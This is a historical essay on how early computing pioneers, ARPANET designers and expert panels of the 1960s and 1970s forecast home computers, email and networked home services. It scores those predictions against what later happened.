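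### What the pioneers told Christopher Evans

At about the time the Altair appeared, Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, was interviewing the people who had built the first computers while they were still alive. He usually ended by asking how they had once thought computing would develop, and how they expected it to progress over the next 10 or 20 years. Evans died at 48 before finishing the project, and the Science Museum in London released 20 recordings as *The Pioneers of Computing*.

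Their answers to the second question fall mostly under a few headings:

- Cost. John Pinkerton, a leading engineer on the LEO business computer, expected processing and storage to go on getting cheaper. So did Arthur Burks, who had worked on ENIAC, and the German pioneer Konrad Zuse, who added that he saw some danger in cheap machine intelligence.
- Size and power. John Atanasoff, who had built an early electronic calculating machine in Iowa, expected smaller computers that would use less electricity. Zuse thought a machine equal to his room-sized Z3 of 1941 would fit in a pocket within a year or two.
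- Networks. Ralph Slutz, who had worked on early American computers, described small machines that would dial up a large "computer utility" whenever they needed help. Donald Davies, who developed packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks that the internet uses, predicted "almost unlimited communications".
- Machine intelligence. Allen Coombs and Jack Good, who had both worked with Alan Turing, expected machines that learned, or that worked more like a brain. Donald Michie expected computers to become expert assistants in many sciences, including the science of machine intelligence itself, so that progress would feed on itself. He thought scientists would realize this between 1980 and 1985.

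Several pioneers declined to guess. Herman Goldstine, who had worked on ENIAC, pointed out that ten years earlier everybody had said the terminal was the answer, and now people seemed to want small computers of their own. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two chief designers, thought people could not see far ahead. F.C. Williams of Manchester said he had made one computer, thought one out of one was a good score, and so had not made any more.

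A columnist who had transcribed the recordings for the museum wrote decades later that everyone who ventured an opinion "got nearly everything right". That is fair on cost, size and the growth of networks, but too generous elsewhere. Pinkerton said that the cost of communications would not fall, while Davies correctly said that it could fall a very long way. But Davies also expected electronics to become only two to ten times faster, whereas the clock rate of small computers rose from the Altair's 2 megahertz to more than 100 megahertz by the mid-1990s. Harold Hazen, an expert on control systems, wrongly thought that circuit elements were close to their smallest possible size. Michie's research assistants did arrive, but about forty years later than he predicted.

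The bigger problem with the verdict is that the pioneers said so little about how people would use computers. Pinkerton came closest to a social forecast with his prediction, striking for the mid-1970s, that everybody would want direct personal access to computing, but he did not say what for. Slutz had engineers and laboratories in mind, and Michie had scientists. In the answers the columnist quotes, nobody mentions writing letters, playing games, shopping or the home.

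This silence should not count too heavily against the pioneers. Evans asked about the progress of computing, so an engineer would naturally have answered about machines. The quotations are also a selection, and Coombs's reply alone ran to 1,500 words. Still, the quotations don't show that the pioneers foresaw the digital age, because a person can get nearly everything right about the cost and size of computers without saying anything about how people will live with them.

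### The computers in the closet

By the early 1980s the industry no longer doubted the home market. Sales of personal computers more than doubled in 1983, and makers expected to sell 7 million home computers in 1984, but they sold only 4.8 million. In Fourmilab's *The Computer Revolution*, written during the slump, the software executive John Walker recalled that almost anybody in the business in the 1960s and early 1970s would have predicted computers in every home if told how far prices would fall. People would use them for communicating, writing, shopping and banking. Walker wrote that computers could now do all of this at a price nearly every family could afford, but they weren't selling.

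Price was not the obstacle at the bottom of the market. In December 1983, COMPUTE! (1983) reported that the Commodore 64 was selling for under $200 and the simpler VIC-20 for under $100. Cheaper machines mainly hurt their makers. Coleco lost $259 million on its Adam computer in 1984 and dropped it, Mattel and Timex left the business, and IBM stopped making its home model, the PCjr. According to Time, the number of personal computer manufacturers fell in two years from more than 200 to about 150, and the number of computer magazines from some 150 in 1983 to about 40.

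Apple predicted that the compact Apple IIc, introduced in April 1984, would sell 100,000 units a month. It averaged about 100,000 a year, according to *A Computer for Every Home?*, a history of the slump. Apple had overestimated sales by a factor of 12, nine years after Roberts underestimated them by a factor of at least 25.

The same history blames the gap between the advertisements and the experience of owning a computer. The advertisements showed cheerful families doing useful things, with games as a bonus. A person who switched on a Commodore 64 saw a line about free memory, the word READY and a blinking cursor. Keeping an address book on it took more work than keeping one on cards, and a bad disk could erase all the addresses. Early Radio Shack advertisements had shown a housewife sorting recipes on a computer at the kitchen table, the use that Moore had found ridiculous. In *The Morning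 After*, a speech to fellow enthusiasts, D'Ignazio (1984) complained that nine years into the personal computing revolution, its leaders had still not managed to explain computers to the average person.

Olsen seems to have noticed the problem early. In a fragment of a 1982 article in the trade magazine *Infosystems*, again from Google Books and without its context, he remarks that "the home computers are in closets unused". How many were in closets is unknown. Time's figures imply that the industry sold nearly 10 million home computers in 1983 and 1984, while *Computer Use in the United States*, the Census Bureau's report for October 1984, counted just under 7 million households that had one. Christmas sales after the survey explain part of the difference, and Time did not say whether its figures covered only American homes, but the difference is large enough that many machines could have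 been abandoned.

The forecast of a computer in every home was therefore decades early, though most of the predicted uses were right. In December 1998, only 42 percent of American households had a computer, according to InternetNews' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans*.

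## Why did email surprise the designers of the internet's forerunner?

The designers of the ARPANET did not expect email to become the most popular use of the network. They had planned it as a way to use distant computers, and most of them thought of messages as a small extra. Yet they had an easier job than the people who predicted home computers, who had to guess what strangers would do with them. The ARPANET's first users would be computer researchers like the designers, and many of those researchers were already sending each other messages on shared machines.

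The head of the project did, however, list a message service as a possible use in 1967, two years before the network opened.

### What the network was for

By 1966 Robert Taylor was running the ARPA computing office that Licklider had once headed. ARPA had bought large computers for a few laboratories, and Taylor wanted researchers elsewhere to be able to use them too. ARPA's director gave him the first $1 million within 20 minutes, according to *An Early History of the Internet* (2010) by Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory at UCLA became the network's first site.

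Taylor recruited Lawrence Roberts, a network specialist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to run the project. Roberts had worked on the TX-2, a one-of-a-kind computer, so nobody elsewhere could run his programs. "Everything I did was useless to the rest of the world," he told an interviewer in 1989, as quoted in *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy, 1996).

The program was officially called "Resource Sharing Computer Networks". *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that built the network, gives its two objectives as gaining experience in connecting computers and making computer research more productive by sharing resources. A researcher at one site was meant to be able to run any program on another site's computer without anyone modifying it. In fiscal year 1969, ARPA estimated that duplicated work more than doubled national spending on creating and maintaining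 software. Surviving a nuclear war was not among the aims. Kleinrock traces that myth to Paul Baran of RAND, who had designed a military network to survive one. Baran later surveyed experts about computers in the home.

When Roberts and Kleinrock asked the first sites how much outside traffic they would accept, many at first refused to accept any because their own users already kept the machines busy. The planners also had trouble predicting what people would do on the network. Roberts and Wessler (1971), in *The ARPA Network*, called it "extremely difficult" to estimate traffic. They suggested, as one approach, looking at sites getting computing power from one another, which they thought would probably be the first activity.

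Roberts was wrong about resource sharing even before mail arrived. The plan was for computers to exchange programs and data while people worked on their own machines. Most early users just wanted to use a distant computer from a terminal, as Roberts recalls in History of Computer Communications' *Early Surprises*. The builders responded with a new device, first delivered in August 1971, that connected up to 63 terminals directly to the network.

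### From one machine to many

Users of a single computer were sending each other electronic mail before the ARPANET existed. MIT's time-sharing system had hundreds of registered users by 1965, and they could store files on its disks. People who worked in different places began leaving each other files with names like TO TOM in shared directories.

Around the start of 1965, three members of the programming staff proposed a MAIL command for modest uses. The system would tell users that it had backed up their files, users would send criticisms to the programmers who wrote the commands, and those programmers would write to the editor of the manual. Tom Van Vleck and Noel Morris, who had just joined the research staff, asked about the command, learned that nobody had time to write it, and wrote it themselves that summer.

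Managers at first resisted letting users send each other letters because they thought it would waste resources, according to Van Vleck's *The History of Electronic Mail*. But the computer's operators needed a way to tell users when they had restored a lost file from tape. Van Vleck argued for a program that would let any user write to any other, because it would have more general uses, "which we would discover after it was implemented". If Van Vleck remembers the argument correctly, this was a very good forecast, though it named no specific use. People were soon writing to each other about personal matters as well as work.

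Van Vleck and Morris also foresaw that people might misuse the command to message everybody, so they wrote it to let only a few privileged people do so. In about 1971, a member of Van Vleck's own team used that privilege to send a long anti-war message to all the users, who by then numbered more than a thousand. Other people at MIT worried that the Post Office, which had a legal monopoly on mail, might demand a stamp for each message. A professor eventually asked a senior postal official, who said to forget about it.

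By the end of the 1960s, most time-sharing systems had some kind of mailbox, but it reached only users of the same machine and was of limited value when many of them worked in the same building. *Talking Headers* (Hafner and Lyon, 1996) quotes a user whose colleague in the next office constantly sent mail and was surprised each time the user walked over to reply.

Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, sent the first mail between computers over the ARPANET in late 1971 (Hafner and Lyon put it in 1972). He already had a mail program for users of one machine and an experimental program that copied files across the network. Combining them let him add a message to a mailbox file on another computer. He used the @ sign to separate the user's name from the computer's name, because no one's name would contain it. The first message went between two machines in the firm's Cambridge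 office, and Tomlinson later called its content "completely forgettable". In the second, he told other users that network mail existed and how to address it.

The program spread quickly because Tomlinson had written it for a popular computer, the PDP-10. Nine of the 24 network sites planned for March 1972 used that model. The firm included network mail in the next release of its operating system, early in 1972. That August, a group led by Abhay Bhushan at MIT published a way for different kinds of computer to exchange mail, which added mail to the network's standard method of transferring files.

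### Three-quarters of the traffic

The usual evidence of email's success is that it made up three-quarters of ARPANET traffic by 1973. The figure goes back to Hafner and Lyon, who attribute it to a study that Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director, commissioned that year. They do not give the study's title or say whether it counted messages, packets or bits. Van Vleck repeats the figure but credits it to Wikipedia.

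Mail's share of the traffic depends on whether one counts actions or data. If three people each send a short note and a fourth transfers a large file, mail accounts for three-quarters of the actions but very little of the data. Robert Kahn, who led the network's system design at Bolt Beranek and Newman, recalled that people probably used mail more often than anything else, but that some other activities probably transmitted more bits. In a 1976 paper on message technology, T.H. Myer and D.W. Dodds called mail the "most visible (if not the heaviest)" part of the traffic. Both descriptions would fit a study that counted actions. Kleinrock says that mail became the majority of the traffic in less than a year, but he doesn't give a unit either.

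The 75 percent figure also depends on where the count was made. A 1977 study cited by Hardy found that 60 to 80 percent of ARPANET messages went to people in the same office area, and a message between two users of the same computer did not have to cross the network. Mail was almost certainly the network's most popular activity by 1973, but 75 percent can't be treated as a measurement of data until the original study is found.

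Lukasik helped make mail popular. He took a 30-pound portable terminal on trips, checked his messages every hour during meetings, and encouraged everybody around him to use mail. ARPA's managers noticed that mail was the fastest way to get the director's approval. Researchers who depended on ARPA for money therefore had a good reason to use it, whatever they thought of the technology.

### Was mail in the plans?

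In an undergraduate history thesis at Berkeley, Hardy argues that network mail "never factored into early ARPANET plans" and was "completely unanticipated". The documents he examined describe the sharing of programs, data and machines. Frank Heart, who led the team that built the physical network, said in a 1990 interview that people thought mail was nice, but that "nobody imagined it was going to be the explosion of excitement and interest" it became. In 1976, when memories were fresher, Myer and Dodds wrote that the message service "just happened", and that its birth and early growth were unplanned, unanticipated and unsupported.

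Roberts gave a different account. Feinler and Vittal (2022), in *Email Innovation Timeline*, say that the initial plan of October 1967 listed five reasons for building a network: load sharing, a message service, data sharing, program sharing and remote login. But they cite a history that Roberts published in 1986, when the importance of mail was already well known, so the list needs checking against the original plan.

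The 1967 paper mentions a message service, so Roberts did not add it with hindsight. But he wrote in that paper that carrying messages between people was not an important reason to connect scientific computers. The 1986 list leaves out that judgment and puts the message service second. History of Computer Communications reports that Roberts believed mail would be an important application, although it appeared in none of the original specifications. If so, he must have changed his mind after 1967.

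Other people had thought of network mail before Tomlinson sent any. Van Vleck remembers Licklider mentioning mail between computers in a conversation in about 1968, and says that linking the mail systems of different machines was one of the earliest applications proposed for the ARPANET. In July 1971, a few months before Tomlinson's experiment, R.W. Watson published a proposal for a "Mail Box Protocol", though it is not clear that anyone ever used it. *Historical Tracing from Concept to Reality over 5 decades?* (Crocker, 2020) points out that mail was an integral part of the work on file transfer in 1971, which makes it hard to call mail an accident. Dave Crocker, who worked on early mail at UCLA, thinks the accidental part was Tomlinson's shortcut, which was much simpler than what others were considering.

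Hardy's own evidence also weakens his argument from the documents. ARPA reports and journal articles hardly mentioned mail until about 1976, although ARPA's managers and researchers had by then been using it heavily for years. Kahn's July 1972 report for Bolt Beranek and Newman, for instance, still had the title *Resource Sharing Computer Communication Networks*. Since the documents of 1974 leave out mail even though everyone was using it, its absence from the documents of 1968 can't prove that nobody had thought of it.

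There were several reasons to keep quiet about email. Tomlinson suggested that it was such a natural use of a network that nobody thought it required any research, and said that people had "scarcely considered" it as a social phenomenon. The engineers were also busy with difficult problems such as routing. Money probably mattered too, because Congress was pressing ARPA to do work with direct military uses. Lukasik was furious to find a folder on computer-assisted choreography in the computing office. ARPA could defend the network more easily as a way to save on expensive computers than as a way for professors to write to each other.

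The participants' accounts are more consistent than they first appear. Several of them had thought of network mail, and at least one had written the idea down, but none is on record before 1971 as saying it would be the main use of the ARPANET. In the terms used for the 1982 videotex study, they named the use but didn't identify it as the most important one. The telephone industry had once made a similar mistake about friendly conversation.

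People who started from communication rather than computing did plan for people to communicate through computers. In 1970 Murray Turoff developed EMISARI, which had human communication as a main purpose, for the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, whose regional offices needed to exchange information, survey opinions and make decisions together. Officials dialed into it from terminals to coordinate President Nixon's wage and price freeze in 1971, the year of Tomlinson's first message. EMISARI ran on a single computer and was separate from the ARPANET.

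### Licklider's change of subject

Licklider, who is often credited with foreseeing the internet, predicted different things in different papers. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he imagined a "thinking center" 10 or 15 years in the future that would combine a library with advanced computing. These centers would form a network, and their users would share the cost of the huge memories and complex programs. The ARPANET opened nine years later, close to his estimate. But the paper is about a person working with a computer, and it does not mention people using the network to write to each other.

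Licklider's memorandum of April 1963 to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network" has the same gap. He was by then at ARPA, and he wanted the laboratories he funded to agree on common conventions so that their time-sharing systems could work together. He gave many examples of how this would be useful, all of them about using programs and data located elsewhere. The recipients included McCarthy and most of the other leading figures in American computing.

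Licklider was interested in human communication before email succeeded, so Hardy oversimplifies in concluding from these two texts that he came round to it only afterwards. According to Kleinrock, Licklider and Welden Clark outlined in May 1962 how networked computers could support social interaction. In April 1968, more than a year before the ARPANET opened, Licklider and Taylor published *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which Hardy's bibliography does not list.

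The 1968 paper was mainly about communication between people. Licklider and Taylor argued that people communicate by comparing mental models of the same thing, and that a computer could help by displaying a model that everyone could see and change. They described "on-line interactive communities" and said the network would offer subscriptions to investment advice, tax counseling, announcements of cultural and sports events, and information selected for a person's field. Much of this came true decades later.

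The paper comes close to describing email. "You will not send a letter or a telegram," Licklider and Taylor wrote. People would instead link their files to those of the people they wanted to reach, perhaps with a "coefficient of urgency", and they would seldom telephone because the network would connect their consoles. Crocker reads this as a strong hint of messaging and thinks it unreasonable to expect such a paper to get the details right. Licklider and Taylor were wrong to expect the computer to replace the letter with something more advanced. Tomlinson's users were happy with a faster letter, and early network mail even copied the headings of an office memo, including "cc" for carbon copy.

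Licklider and Taylor also wrote, perhaps as a joke, that unemployment would disappear forever because the whole population would be busy debugging programs online.

Licklider and Taylor had both run the office that paid for the ARPANET, so their 1968 paper shows that the network's sponsors could imagine people communicating through it. Yet Roberts's formal plan, submitted two months later, promised to increase the productivity of computer resources "through resource sharing". The vision of online communities did not become a specification for the engineers. Hardy and Heart describe mail as a surprise, which is accurate for the project but not for everything its founders had written.

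### Kleinrock's forecast

In a UCLA press release on July 3, 1969, two months before the first piece of the network arrived, Kleinrock predicted the spread of "computer utilities". Like the electric and telephone utilities, they would serve "individual homes and offices across the country".

In 2010 Kleinrock interpreted this sentence generously. He took "computer utilities" to anticipate web services, the comparison with electricity to anticipate an always-on network that people can plug into anywhere, and "homes and offices" to anticipate access for everyone. The last interpretation is fair, but in the other two he read a good deal into a short sentence. The idea of computing as a utility was also common among supporters of time-sharing, including McCarthy, whose 1970 paper described home terminals in far more detail. Kleinrock did at least predict service in homes before the ARPANET had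 any working sites, but he gave no date, and the sentence does not describe what people would do with the service at home.

Kleinrock admits more openly than most forecasters that he did not foresee "the powerful social networking side of the Internet" or how quickly its effect on society would grow. He forecast the Internet's adoption well but did not forecast how people would use it.

Still, Kleinrock was an early social user of the network. In September 1973 he flew home to Los Angeles from a conference in Brighton and realized he had left his electric razor behind. He guessed that someone in England might still be online, though it was 3 a.m. there, so he searched the network and found Roberts. They typed messages to each other on a split screen, and a mutual friend brought the razor back the next day. "I felt I was stretching the Net," Kleinrock told Hafner and Lyon, because this use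 of a Defense Department network seemed slightly improper to him.

### After five years of using it

The engineers' forecasts improved greatly once they had used mail themselves. Myer and Dodds wrote in 1976 that people in the ARPA community had realized they had "something very big, and possibly very important". They had already seen colleagues shift away from the post and the telephone, and they thought network messages could change how people communicated throughout society, in the armed forces, civilian government and private life. Heart, who recalled that nobody had expected mail to be a hit, went further with three colleagues in their final report on the ARPANET, which Feinler and Vittal date to January 1978. They predicted that network mail was "going to sweep the country".

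These use forecasts were correct and early. The ARPANET was still a small research network, and hardly anyone outside research institutions had sent an electronic message. But the forecasters of 1976 had watched their own colleagues take up email, which made it much easier to predict that other people would like it. They mainly had to judge whether the rest of society resembled computer researchers. Myer himself warned in 1977, in a paper with John Vittal, that the ARPANET was a "closed community" devoted to research, and that things could be expected to differ outside it.

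By using mail, people also learned why it was attractive, which none of the earlier papers had explained. When Licklider returned to the subject in 1978 with Albert Vezza, they noted that a person could write tersely and type badly, even to a senior colleague or a near stranger, without giving offense. Unlike the telephone, mail required no small talk, left a record, and did not need both people to be free at the same time. EDP Analyzer, a data processing publication, reported in 1977 that engineers, managers and others were using ARPANET message services many times a day, when it suited them. None of these advantages depended on advanced technology, so an engineer looking for hard technical problems could easily have overlooked them.

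Licklider and Vezza now called the sharing of information "the most important type of resource sharing", keeping the network's original purpose but changing what it meant. They expected the network's descendants to become "the nervous system of the world" and wanted them to be "dictator-proof". They hoped that networks would connect researchers in developing countries more closely with the main centers of science, but warned of "electronic imperialism" by the countries that controlled the technology.

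Experience also made people better at predicting trouble. In November 1975 Jon Postel, who edited the network's technical notes, published one called "On the Junk Mail Problem", two and a half years before the first commercial junk mail arrived on the ARPANET in May 1978.

By then, network users had begun to use email to discuss the future of networks. They also set up mailing lists on subjects such as science fiction and wine tasting, which sent each message to every member. The science fiction list at times produced so many messages that it threatened to jam the network. Administrators let such lists continue after users persuaded them that the volume of mail was a useful research problem for military command networks.

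Human-Nets, the list on which Weinstein criticized videotex in 1982, was about how people use computers and networks. Its members discussed "Worldnet", a worldwide computer network that did not yet exist, and hoped it would carry open discussion across borders. They also talked about how computers affected adolescents and whether programmers should use their jargon at home. In May 1981, one member, Clyde Hoover, told the others to leave the jargon at work and "be a regular human being".

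About 25 of the 122 messages in the Human-Nets issues from May and June 1981 were about behavior on the list itself. Members already called angry or ranting messages "flaming". The computer scientist Les Earnest explained in a 1980 article that people lost their tempers more easily in this medium than in slower ones, because mild disagreement felt like an insult when it quickly reached hundreds of readers. The list's editor had learned to hold back messages that looked like flaming.

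## What did expert panels of the 1960s and 1970s expect people to do with a networked home?

The panels expected households of the 1980s to request news, lessons, films, groceries and bank transfers from a distant computer. Nearly all of these services reached the home, but usually fifteen years or more later than the panels expected. The panels paid little attention to people writing to one another.

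The best-documented surveys date from about 1970, just before email spread through the ARPANET. A network engineer, a computer company and a journalist each asked experts about the future of the home or of news delivered to it, and recorded the answers in enough detail to check them today.

### How a Delphi study runs

Two of the three surveys used the Delphi method or something close to it. Wylie, in *Study of Advanced Applications*, an IBM report of 1971, explains why RAND developed it. When experts meet in a room, the most prestigious have too much influence, people hesitate to back down from a position they have stated publicly, and a majority soon attracts followers. A Delphi study lets the experts exchange opinions without meeting:

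1. The organizers send each panelist a questionnaire. It may list possible developments or ask the panelist to suggest some. The panelist estimates when each will happen.
2. The organizers work out the middle and the spread of the answers and send these back, usually with anonymous comments. Each panelist can keep the original estimate or change it, and those far from the group explain why.
3. Further questionnaires pass these reasons around until the estimates settle down or the panel has clearly split into camps.

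The RAND researchers T.J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote up a long-range forecasting study of this kind in September 1964. In *The Information Machines* (1971), Bagdikian cites it as a source for his method of surveying experts on the future of news.

IBM's organizers sent out four questionnaires. In these, panelists proposed new uses for computers, rated their value, estimated when they would arrive and named outside events that might speed them up or delay them. They also listed what the machines would need to do. The panel proposed 134 uses, and the organizers took the 108 most important through the whole process.

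*Round 2 Comments* (1975), a computer file from an apparently Canadian survey on home services, shows how panelists could experience the feedback. The panel included housewives, students and welfare workers as well as researchers. One panelist noticed that the researchers no longer held extreme views on one of the services, and wondered whether the people who knew most were simply more moderate. The researchers may equally have moved toward the group. Another panelist had no copy of the first-round answers and lost interest in the second round. Some comments were perceptive. One person suggested that customers might choose between a cheap service with little privacy and an expensive one with more, and another liked the idea of playing chess or poker over the network.

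Delphi tends to produce agreement, but a panel can agree on the wrong date. Wylie warned readers not to treat a consensus as "the truth about the future" and added that a forecast can change what happens. For example, a prediction of severe pollution may lead people to prevent it.

Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, raised the more basic objection that it is unclear how to pick experts who will forecast demand well, and that people who choose to specialize in a technology often have a stake in its rapid growth. He considered potential customers' opinions worthless for predicting demand.

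### Baran's thirty services

Paul Baran, the network designer, left RAND and helped found the Institute for the Future. One of his first projects there had an ARPA grant and led to a 1971 report on urban telecommunications, according to the institute's *Forecasting the Internet*.

In 1970 Baran also ran a questionnaire survey about the market for two-way services to the home. His paper *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) considers the likely demand for thirty services and estimates that the industry would essentially start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. The United States had about 85 million households in the early 1980s, so this is roughly $235 a year per household, or a little under $20 a month.

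Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011), published shortly after Baran's death, quoted four of the thirty service descriptions from the 1971 report. The full text of the list appears on a Heritage Foundation web page with an unrelated title, *Britain Improves Social Security*. That page credits a 1976 issue of the magazine *Electronics* and does not name Baran, but its wording matches the four descriptions on Boing Boing almost exactly.

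Many of the descriptions are specific. The "dedicated newspaper" would have its pages arranged to suit the reader's preferences. A person looking for a Japanese restaurant would see menus, prices and perhaps table locations, and could make a reservation. The screen in the home would "flash" any sale, within a chosen distance, of goods the user had asked about. Letters would travel between home facsimile machines, and a secretary somewhere else would type up dictation.

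The thirty services divide up as follows:

- Twenty-two deliver something from a business or institution to a customer. They include newspapers, films, courses, shopping, banking, timetables, weather forecasts and legal information.
- Four are for paid work: contact with colleagues and clients by video, remote secretaries, access to company files, and meetings in which a computer takes part.
- Three carry messages that could be private: household mail, message recording and answering services.
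- One is a personal calendar with reminders.

Household mail is the only service on Baran's list that is clearly an exchange between private individuals. His example of message recording is a patient showing a doctor a rash, and the answering service mostly stores incoming calls. Even if all three are counted as private exchanges, they make up only a tenth of the list.

### Scoring ten of them

People now send letters electronically from home, as forecast in the survey, but the service came late and used different equipment. Very few households had email by 1990, which is a reasonable deadline because the Institute for the Future's catalogue lists Baran's report on the survey under a title covering 1970 to 1990. The forecast was for images of paper, but people typed their messages instead. That mistake is understandable. Elton recalls that technical experts in the late 1970s expected electronic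 mail to beat facsimile easily in business, but facsimile caught on first.

Household mail comes tenth on the list from Baran's respondents, behind the remote secretary. The list may well be ranked by expected demand, since it is not grouped by subject. One electronic newspaper is second and another is twentieth, and courses for adults are scattered between seventh and twenty-first place. If so, the respondents ranked household mail too low, because email became the most common online activity at home.

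The table applies the same tests to ten services. The dates are approximate, and the last column assumes that the order is a ranking.

| Service and place on the list | Did it come? | When was it common at home? | Was its place about right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated newspaper (2) | Yes, on screens | 2000s | Yes |
| Computer-aided school instruction (3) | Partly, as a supplement to school | 2000s | Too high |
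| Shopping (4) | Yes | Around 2000 | Yes |
| Plays and movies from a library (6) | Yes | Around 2010 | Yes, though it looked too high in 2000 |
| Remote secretary (9) | Rarely | Never | Too high |
| Household mail (10) | Yes, as email | Late 1990s | Too low |
| Banking (22) | Yes | 2000s | Too low |
| Restaurant information and reservations (28) | Yes | 2000s | Yes |
| Library access (29) | Yes, mostly through the web | Late 1990s | Too low |
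| Index of all services (30) | Yes, as web directories and search engines | Late 1990s | Too low |

Nine of the ten services became available in some form, but none was common by 1990, and only four were ranked about right. The most surprising rankings are the last two, library access and the index. These are the entries closest to searching for information, which most adults who went online at home in 2000 did. Baran's index was a price list for the other 29 services, so he probably did not foresee that searching would become an activity in itself.

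A reader who commented on Boing Boing gave the list thirty out of thirty, with some doubt about the secretary. That score is fair if we ask only whether each thing happened at all, but without a deadline, a list's score can keep rising as more predictions come true. Until a few years ago, a strict judge would have marked down the prediction of a computer that joins a meeting, answers factual questions and works out trends, which AI assistants now do.

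Baran's omissions are a better test of his forecast. His list includes no games, although games were the main use of many home computers in the early 1980s. It also has nothing that ordinary people make for strangers to read or watch. Another reader on Boing Boing pointed out that Baran's user is always a passive consumer. Among other experts of the time, McCarthy foresaw amateur publishing and Kay foresaw games.

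Baran had a broader view than the list of thirty services suggests. His earlier essay, *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*, contains far more about how people would treat one another. He expected large-screen television calls between people in every home, and portable telephones that would ring at the wrong moment with a wrong number. He feared that with enough channels, each political group would live with its own version of reality and find it hard to talk to the others. He also warned against instant electronic voting. Some of the essay was wrong, such as the suggestion that cities might become as outdated as small farms because people would no longer need to meet.

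The difference probably arose because the survey was about a market, and respondents looking for things to sell to a household thought of newspapers and films. That only partly excuses the omission, since telephone companies had been making money from private conversation for decades and a market survey could have asked about it too.

### IBM's confidential forecast

IBM ran its Delphi study with GUIDE, an association of organizations that used IBM computers. The panelists came from GUIDE's members and from IBM. They received a summary of the results, but IBM kept the longer version confidential.

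The panel expected more than 1% of American families to have a home terminal sometime between 1980 and 1985. Cable television companies would install two-way lines, mainly to sell entertainment and news on request. Once the lines could connect any home to any service, other businesses would offer teaching, shopping, banking, burglar alarms and control of household appliances. Office staff would work at home and visit the office only when they had to, scheduling each visit like a business trip. Office workers did this on a large scale only in 2020, during the pandemic.

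The panelists also rated how much each use would affect society. In the table, a higher score means a bigger effect. The dates refer to use in 1 percent of homes, except in the last row, where the threshold was 5 percent.

| Home use | Panelists expecting it by 1985 | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching by computer | 84% | 3.41 |
| One terminal with several uses | 76% | 2.64 |
| Shopping | 85% | 2.32 |
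| News and entertainment on request | 72% | 2.22 |
| Electronic delivery of newspapers, magazines and mail | 54% | 2.08 |

IBM's panel placed teaching far ahead of everything else. It gave mail, the most popular home use of the internet in 2000, no entry of its own. Mail appears only as one of the papers that a terminal might print out, in the category the panel considered least important. The panel also rated news and entertainment the least useful to the public and the least profitable of the five categories, which is odd, since Wylie expected entertainment to be the reason for installing the lines.

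IBM did better than most forecasters at asking why a family would want a service. The questionnaires raised the possibility of a 50 percent increase in working couples, who would have less time to go to stores. Of the 56 panelists who answered, 34 thought this would or might affect the date for home shopping. For home teaching, the questionnaires raised the possibility that at least a tenth of the high schools in the ten largest cities would close because of conflict, poor teaching or lack of money, and 40 of 50 panelists thought this would or might make a difference. Perhaps the panel's enthusiasm for teaching by computer had more to do with the troubles of city schools around 1970 than with anything known about computers.

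Panelists also rated their own expertise on each use, and the self-described experts' forecasts were close to those of the whole panel. Sixteen of the 17 experts on home teaching expected it by 1985, a slightly higher share than in the whole panel. For shopping, the share was 14 of 17, slightly lower than in the whole panel. These differences mean little because each group of experts was so small.

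Whether the main forecast came true depends on what counts as a terminal. By 1984 the share of American households with a computer was far above the panel's 1 percent, but the panel had in mind a device connected to a network. *Information Technologies in the Home* reports that 300,000 households, about a third of 1 percent, had two-way cable television in 1983. Computers could also connect by telephone, but only about 15 percent of the more capable home computers sold that year had the modem needed to do so.

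The equipment's price was not the main obstacle. IBM's panel thought a terminal with several uses would have to cost between $500 and $1,500. By the end of 1983, the cheapest home computers cost far less, although the buyer still needed a modem and something worth connecting to.

### Bagdikian's machines

The journalist Ben Bagdikian wrote *The Information Machines* at RAND. He thanked Baran as a constant source of insight into computers, so his book and Baran's survey are not entirely independent.

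Bagdikian surveyed about 25 men, most of them research executives at communications companies. For each device, they estimated the chance of "widespread adoption" in five, ten and twenty-five years, choosing from 0, 20, 50 or at least 80 percent. Bagdikian did not define "widespread". He later used the date when the panel saw a 50 percent chance as its forecast, so his dates are less exact than they look. His appendix plots 44 predictions, with separate lines for specialists in each device and for panelists from related fields.

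The specialists usually expected their own devices to arrive sooner, and a few of the most distinguished were the most optimistic of all. Bagdikian thought this could mean either that they were too enthusiastic or that they understood the devices better. At least two cases now favor the panelists from related fields:

- Specialists expected cable television to be widespread by 1978, while the others suggested 1983. In 1983, 39 percent of households had cable, so both groups were early, but the specialists were further off.
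- Specialists in facsimile expected home machines to be widespread by 1994. The others gave them only a 30 percent chance even by the end of the century. Offices adopted facsimile, but it never became common in homes.

Bagdikian's own figures show why a newspaper printed at home was unlikely. An average weekday paper had 53 pages, so a home machine would have to print more than 100 square feet of paper every day, while a newspaper company could print and deliver a page for half a cent or less.

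The panel expected people to be able to request information from home and get an immediate answer by 1990 (1987, according to the specialists). This was roughly a decade too early, since fewer than half of households were online even in 2000. The panel was right to doubt that computers would understand normal speech by 2000. It also described fairly well how people would read the news. Editors would choose a standard set of items and update it continuously, and readers could ask for more on any item.

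Of the 44 predictions, four are about how a consumer would order material, six are about how it would arrive, and none is about people communicating with one another. This omission is less surprising than how short the mail section is in Baran's list, because the subject here was the future of news. Bagdikian did mention conversations by color television and mail by video or facsimile in the text.

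His best social forecast was about inequality. He worried that home access to libraries and teaching would mainly help the children of affluent parents and deepen class divisions. He thought cities might one day require basic communications equipment in every home, as they already required running water.

### What happened when the services went on sale

The industry did start in about 1980, as Baran had predicted, but with very few customers. In the early 1980s the two main American services for home computer owners, The Source and CompuServe, had fewer than 27,000 subscribers between them, according to Time's *May the Source Be with You*, equal to about 0.03 percent of the number of households. The average bill at The Source was no more than about $25 a month, close to what Baran's estimate implies for every home in the country. If all 27,000 subscribers paid that much, the two companies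 took in about $8 million a year, while Baran expected the industry to reach $20 billion eventually. The Source alone hoped to have about half a million customers within three years.

By 1982 Baran was promoting his own two-way cable system. In his paper *PacketCable*, he admitted that few expectations had lasted "as long and with such fervor" as that of interactive cable. He blamed the delay on a chicken-and-egg problem. A new service could pay its way only once people had bought the equipment to use it, and they had no reason to buy the equipment before there were services.

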